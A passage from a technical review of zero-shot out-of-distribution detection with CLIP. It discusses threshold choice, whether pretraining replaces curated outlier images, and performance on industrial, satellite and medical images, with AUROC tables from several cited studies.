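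Copying a threshold from another task doesn't work well because the scores depend on the lists of names. For example, MCM's threshold was about 0.011 with 100 ID classes but has to be near 0.001 with 1,000. CLIPN's built-in cut-offs remove the need to choose a threshold, but the share of ID images they reject is unknown.

A user could also collect unlabelled images after deployment and reject the lowest-scoring 5%. This fails if outliers are common. For example, if 20% of the images are outliers, the rule rejects at most a quarter of them.

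The most reliable solution is to collect some ID images. They don't need class labels, but a person has to confirm that each one belongs to some ID class. With 100 such images and a threshold at the fifth-lowest score, the detector will usually reject between 2% and 10% of future ID images. With 1,000 images and a threshold at the fiftieth-lowest score, the range narrows to about 4% to 6%. A detector that uses these images is no longer zero-shot under the definition of Miyai and colleagues. If the images are also labeled, the user could train on some of them.

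Even a well-chosen threshold can fail when the image style changes. In the tests with sketches as ID images, FPR95 is computed with a new threshold that accepts 95% of the sketches. A deployed detector would keep its threshold from photographs and might reject far more than 5% of the sketches. ImageNet-FS-X is closer to real use because it pools ID images of all styles, so a detector's AUROC falls if it gives low scores to familiar objects in an unfamiliar style.

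## Whether broad pretraining replaces curated outliers

CLIP rejects many outliers without training on any images labelled as outliers. This could mean that pretraining makes outlier images unnecessary, or only that a detector now needs fewer of them. A more modest claim is that outliers are still chosen, but now through the pretraining data and the word list. The evidence for these claims differs a good deal.

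### CLIP with and without outlier images

In *Exposing Outlier Exposure*, Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2022) tested CLIP both ways. Their main task has one ID class at a time. In CIFAR-10, for example, when ships are the ID class, the other nine classes supply the test outliers. The researchers repeat this for every class and average the AUROC.

Without training, their CLIP detector compares each image with two texts, such as "a photo of a ship" and "a photo of something". The score is the probability of the second text:

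$$A(x)=\frac{e^{s_{\text{something}}(x)/\tau}}{e^{s_{\text{ID}}(x)/\tau}+e^{s_{\text{something}}(x)/\tau}},\qquad \tau=0.01$$

A high score here means an outlier. If a picture of a ship has a similarity of 0.27 with its own text and 0.22 with "something", it scores 0.007. A picture with similarities of 0.20 and 0.23 scores 0.95. The word "something" works as a single, very general negative label.

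For the version with outliers, they fine-tuned CLIP to lower this score on ID training images and raise it on auxiliary images. The auxiliary images came from 80 Million Tiny Images for CIFAR-10, and from the parts of ImageNet-22K outside ImageNet-1k for 30 ImageNet classes. They also trained networks from scratch, some on ID images alone and others as ordinary classifiers that separate ID images from outliers. The table gives average AUROC.

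| ID classes come from | From scratch, ID images only | From scratch, with outliers | CLIP, no training | CLIP, tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64.8% | 96.1% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 61.1% | 97.7% | 99.88% | 99.90% |
| 200 bird species (CUB) | 59.0% | 84.1% | 97.1% | 97.5% |
| 47 textures | 56.8% | 73.3% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothes) | 86.3% | 86.4% | 89.0% | 94.7% |
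| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 95.8% | 98.4% | 59.0% | 96.0% |

The first column understates what ID images alone can do, since a stronger method, CSI, reached 94.3% on CIFAR-10 and 91.6% on the ImageNet classes. (For MNIST, the paper's summary prints 97.6%, but its ten separate results average 95.8%.)

On everyday objects and birds, CLIP without any outlier images beats a network trained from scratch with thousands of them. On the ImageNet classes, outlier images improve CLIP by only 0.02 points, so they are unnecessary there. They help more with textures and clothes. On CIFAR-10, the gain is small in absolute terms, but it reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 1.5% to 0.4%.

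However, the last two columns don't isolate the effect of the outliers, because the tuned version also learns from ID images and the untrained version uses none. On the digits, CLIP rises from 59.0% to 96.0% with tuning, but a network with no pretraining and no outliers reaches 95.8%, so ID images alone could account for the whole gain. Comparing test images with the CLIP vectors of the ID images would have been a useful control.

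PANDA, an older method that starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet, comes closer to such a control because it uses ID images in both versions. Adding outliers raised its AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 96.2% to 98.9%. Outlier images can improve detection with a pretrained network, at least when the pretraining is narrower than CLIP's.

### Several ID classes at once

A deployed classifier has many classes, and its hardest outliers resemble some of them. Liznerski and colleagues also ran the reverse test, in which the outliers come from one class and all the other classes are ID. CLIP then compares each image with every ID class name and with "something".

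| Dataset | From scratch, with outliers | CLIP, no training | CLIP, tuned with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 92.2% | 98.4% |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 88.2% | 97.8% | 99.3% |

Tuning with outliers matters much more here. On CIFAR-10, it cut the share of wrongly ordered pairs from 7.8% to 1.6%. Untuned CLIP did worst when deer were the outliers, probably because horses were among the ID classes. Tuning raised the AUROC for deer from 79.5% to 96.6%. Among the ImageNet classes, the AUROC for hourglass rose from 87.3% to 96.0%.

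Part of this gain again comes from ID images. Part may also come from the choice of outliers, because CIFAR-10's images come from 80 Million Tiny Images. The auxiliary outliers therefore match the test images in size and style, an advantage that few users would have.

The comparison also gives CLIP only one vague negative label, "something", which barely describes a deer. Fort and colleagues had already raised AUROC by 25 points on one pair of datasets by adding the outliers' true names. The comparison therefore shows that outlier images can outperform one vague word, but not whether they would add much to a good list of negative labels. Finding that out would require testing words, images and both together on the same CLIP model.

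### How few outliers are enough

Liznerski and colleagues also varied the number of outliers, but only for networks trained from scratch. With one ID class from ImageNet, an ordinary classifier needed about 256 random outliers to beat CSI's 91.6%. On the birds and ImageNet classes, the ranking of training methods was mostly settled by about 32 outliers.

Below that number, a method that draws a tight boundary around the ID images did better. It minimises

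$$L=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[y_i\,\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2-(1-y_i)\log\big(1-e^{-\lVert\phi(x_i)\rVert^2}\big)\Big]$$

where φ(x) is the network's output vector, y is 1 for an ID image and 0 for an outlier, and the squared length of φ(x) serves as the outlier score. An ID image at the origin costs nothing. An outlier with a squared length of 0.1 costs 2.35, and one with a squared length of 4 costs 0.02. The ID images gather around the origin wherever the outliers happen to lie, so a few unrepresentative outliers do less damage than they do to an ordinary classifier, which only has to put a boundary between the two groups.

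With this method, a single well-chosen outlier gave an AUROC of 79.3% for ten ImageNet classes. This is weak evidence of what a user could achieve, because the researchers used the test score to search for that outlier. Their algorithm evaluated 64 candidates, then bred 50 further generations of 64, training a new network for each evaluation. A badly chosen outlier can hurt detection, and the worst one lowered an ordinary classifier's AUROC to 26.3%, far below chance.

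A wider variety of outlier classes helped less than one might expect. A network trained to separate cars from beavers was already competitive at detecting things other than cars, although the test contained no beavers. Using more outlier classes improved average performance. More outliers were needed when many classes counted as ID, presumably because a few images cannot mark the boundary of a large and scattered group.

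These results only weakly support the claim that pretraining reduces the number of outliers a detector needs, because a few hundred outliers were enough for one ID class without pretraining. Fort and colleagues did use a pretrained network when they trained on ten outlier images, but those images came from the test classes. Settling the question would require plotting AUROC against the number of outliers on the same task for a pretrained network and one trained from scratch.

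### Why more outliers can fail

Outlier exposure becomes less reliable on larger tasks. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 300,000 random images as outliers. Average AUROC over six outlier sets rose from 94.4% to 98.6%. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, the average barely changed, from 79.8% to 79.6%. Detection of house numbers improved by nine points, but detection of resized indoor and outdoor scenes fell by eight.

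They then tested a larger network on ImageNet-1k and on fine-grained datasets of birds, cars and aircraft, using outliers from related classes. The table gives AUROC for ImageNet and the birds, each with an easy and a hard group of unknown classes, and the average over all four datasets.

| Auxiliary outliers | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Birds, easy | Birds, hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
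| None | 80.3% | 75.1% | 88.3% | 79.3% | 84.1% |
| Places | 82.4% | 75.6% | 79.2% | 73.8% | 81.0% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million web photographs) | 79.4% | 72.6% | 75.2% | 70.3% | 74.2% |

(The averages here follow from the eight individual results. The paper prints 71.1% for YFCC-15M, which doesn't match them.)

Scenery images help slightly with ImageNet but do harm with birds, and the largest collection gives the worst result in every column. According to Wang, Vaze and Han, the number of auxiliary images matters less than how close they lie to the test outliers in the network's feature space, with closer images giving better detection. Outlier exposure therefore looks good on small benchmarks, where random images happen to resemble the test outliers, but users of large classifiers still have to guess which outliers they will encounter. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection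 with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) similarly reports that training with outliers generally improves conventional detectors, but that the results are sensitive to the choice of outliers.

Wang, Vaze and Han also fine-tuned CLIP with YFCC-15M as the outliers. They used each of about two dozen datasets in turn as the ID data, and the others as test outliers. This time, distance from the auxiliary images did not consistently predict detection. They suggest this is because CLIP had already trained on these 15 million photographs, and pushing them all away from the ID classes damages what it had learned. Another likely reason is that such a broad collection contains pictures of many ID classes, which the training would then treat as outliers.

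This experiment doesn't contradict the gains that Liznerski and colleagues measured. They removed the relevant test material from their auxiliary images and tuned CLIP with a very small learning rate. But *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) reports that some CLIP models fine-tuned without outliers classify better than the original and detect outliers worse.

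For those who still want outliers near the ID classes, generating them is an alternative to collecting them. *RODEO* (2025) does this for detectors that have to withstand deliberate tampering with their input, after finding that distant auxiliary images work poorly. It picks text labels close to the ID classes, generates images from them, and uses CLIP to discard any image that looks too much like an ID class. Pretraining has not removed the outlier images in this case, but it has taken over the job of checking them. (With only one training outlier, Liznerski and colleagues found the opposite preference: images with the colours of the ID class appeared more often among the worst choices. A near outlier probably needs company to be useful.)

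### What the text adds

If CLIP often needs no outlier images, the reason is probably how it relates images to words. Lee and colleagues attribute its success to three properties. An ID image is on average most similar to its own class name. Its highest similarity to any ID class name also tends to be higher than an outlier's. Finally, subtracting the similarity to a general outlier text, such as "an unrelated object", further separates ID images from outliers.

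Their formal version of the last property is weaker than the claim, because it requires only that the difference be higher on average for ID images than for outliers. Suppose the best ID similarity is 0.05 higher on average for ID images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in each group. If subtracting the outlier text widens the gap to 0.06 but doubles the standard deviation to 0.04, the groups overlap more than before, even though the inequality holds. Whether the subtraction helps depends on the wording of the outlier text.

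Lee and colleagues also argue that image-text models beat models that use only images. An image-only detector checks for departures from the statistics of its training images, so it may accept something that looks like an ID object but is a different kind of thing. Comparing the image with text can distinguish the two. For example, an image-only detector trained on furniture may accept a photo of a car as ordinary, but the photo matches the text "a photo of a chair" poorly.

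The argument is plausible, but the inequality they offer for it proves almost nothing. It guarantees only that an image-text detector does at least as well as the worse of two detectors, one using only images and one using only text. A detector that doesn't use the image is useless, so almost any detector meets this bound. Their experiments favour image-text models, but Bitterwolf and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP could not compete with ImageNet-trained classifiers on NINCO's hand-checked outliers. Training on more than a million labelled ID images can evidently help more than using text.

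In robustness tests, Lee and colleagues found that ordinary image noise has little effect on detection, but rewording the prompts changes it a lot. Corrupting the text in ways that damage its meaning makes detection worse. When words replace outlier images, the choice of words is therefore a bigger concern than image noise.

### Whether CLIP already knows the outliers

Wolves, forests and woven patterns are outliers for a given task, but CLIP has probably seen many captioned pictures of them. A detector that succeeds because its pretraining covered the test outliers may not generalise to others, an objection that Liznerski and colleagues raise against their own results. They answer it with Radford and colleagues' check for duplicate images.

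That check ran a duplicate detector on 35 evaluation datasets and compared CLIP's accuracy on each whole dataset with its accuracy on the images that had no copy in the training data. Nine datasets had no detectable overlap. The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. *Multimodal CLIP Inference for Meta-Few-Shot Image Classification* (2024) reports that the check found a 5% overlap that helps CLIP on CIFAR-100, but no overlap that significantly helps on Textures.

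So few copies cannot explain CLIP's success at detecting outliers. If 3.2% of the test outliers were copies and CLIP ranked them all perfectly, an AUROC of 93.8% on the rest would rise only to 94.0%. However, the duplicate detector may miss some copies, and *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) calls the original analysis insufficiently rigorous. After removing test images that closely resembled images in a small part of the training data, it concluded that overlap had helped CLIP classify photographs in new styles, but it did not measure outlier detection.

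But the objection is mostly about familiar kinds of thing, which a search for duplicate images can't address. CLIP can recognize a wolf in a new photograph even if no copy of that photograph was in its training data.

How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. If an outlier is anything outside the user's list, an object CLIP already knows, such as a wolf, is a fair test, and an application where most objects are common will benefit from CLIP's knowledge of them. But the results are poor evidence of how well these methods detect a newly invented device or an undescribed species. A negative label can catch these only if some existing word fits them, and a "no" text or the MCM score can reject them only if they don't resemble the ID names.

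Outliers that are unfamiliar to the model can still be easy to detect if the ID classes are familiar. CLIP did well on the plain and artificial images that Bitterwolf and colleagues used as unit tests, although those images look very different from ID classes such as dogs. A more informative experiment would be to count how often each outlier's name occurs in a public pretraining collection such as LAION, then check whether outliers with rarer names are harder to detect than others that resemble the ID classes equally closely.

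Unfamiliar ID classes are a bigger problem. Handwritten digits are probably uncommon among captioned web pictures, and "a photo of a six" describes them badly. When six was the ID class, CLIP with no further training had an AUROC of 24.7%, which means it usually scored other digits as more like a six than actual sixes.

### Curation before the user arrives

A user who downloads CLIP and a dictionary hasn't chosen any outliers, but other people's choices, such as the pretraining data, still affect the result. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* used the MCM score to compare models trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection, with models trained on LAION. Among models that classified ID images equally well, those trained on WIT detected outliers better in three scenarios. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) concludes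 that the source of the training data affects detection more than its quantity does, and the paper's results on NINCO are consistent with this. Further training on ImageNet-12K, which covers many more classes than ImageNet-1k, also helped.

These comparisons don't show which property of WIT makes the difference, and outsiders can't examine the collection to find out because OpenAI has not released it. This is a disadvantage compared with outlier exposure, where users can inspect the auxiliary images and delete unsuitable ones.

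The word list is easier to inspect, and it matters at least as much. NegLabel's FPR95 nearly doubled when Wikipedia titles replaced WordNet. Still, choosing words takes far less work than collecting images. One dictionary serves many tasks, and a user can add a missing name in seconds. Of the three claims, the one about moving the curation has the best support, and the move is usually worthwhile where both the model and the words fit the images.

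### Industrial, satellite and medical images

In factory inspection, they don't fit. The MVTec-AD dataset contains photographs of products and materials, where intact examples are the ID images and defective ones are outliers. Liznerski and colleagues gave CLIP the product's name and "something", as before. They also tuned CLIP on intact examples and ImageNet photographs. The table shows AUROC for four of the 15 categories and the average over all 15.

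| Category | CLIP, no training | CLIP, tuned with outliers | From scratch, ID images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 34.8% | 76.0% | 83.0% |
| Wood | 35.5% | 94.3% | 87.7% |
| Leather | 99.9% | 87.4% | 69.3% |
| Pill | 69.4% | 64.5% | 61.3% |
| Average of 15 | 56.4% | 76.2% | 64.0% |

Without tuning, CLIP is below chance in seven of the 15 categories. The label "bottle" fits both intact and cracked bottles, so it doesn't separate them, and "something" doesn't describe a crack. "A photo of a damaged bottle" would at least describe what the model has to detect. Tuning helps on average, but probably not because of the outliers. For networks trained from scratch, the number of ImageNet photographs used as outliers made almost no difference on this dataset, which is unsurprising because photographs of unrelated subjects, such as cats, contain no information about scratches.

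Pretraining is still useful here. A specialised method by Roth and colleagues, which also starts from a pretrained network and learns from intact examples, reaches about 99%. It needs a good set of ID images, which a factory can usually get easily, but no pictures of defects and no names.

A few labelled images don't always recover the loss so well. On the satellite images that Noda and colleagues tested, CoOp with 16 images per class had an AUROC less than four points above MCM's, still close to chance. On their wildlife pictures, LoCoOp's training made CLIP much better at naming the animals, but AUROC was seven points lower than with the same detection score and no training. Labelled ID images teach a model to tell the known classes apart, but not necessarily to recognise images that belong to none of them.

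Real outliers may help more in such fields than with everyday photographs. Fort and colleagues found that they raised AUROC by about 11 points on bacterial DNA, where the pretrained model was weak. But those outliers also came from the test classes, so a laboratory could expect such a gain only for new bacteria it had already encountered.

Another remedy, used in medicine, is to change the pretraining. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* applies the usual CLIP procedure to image-text models built for medical data. Such models can learn links between images and words that general web data may lack. Training them requires enough medical images with accurate descriptions, which are hardest to collect for rare diseases, and those diseases are among the outliers a hospital would most want to catch.
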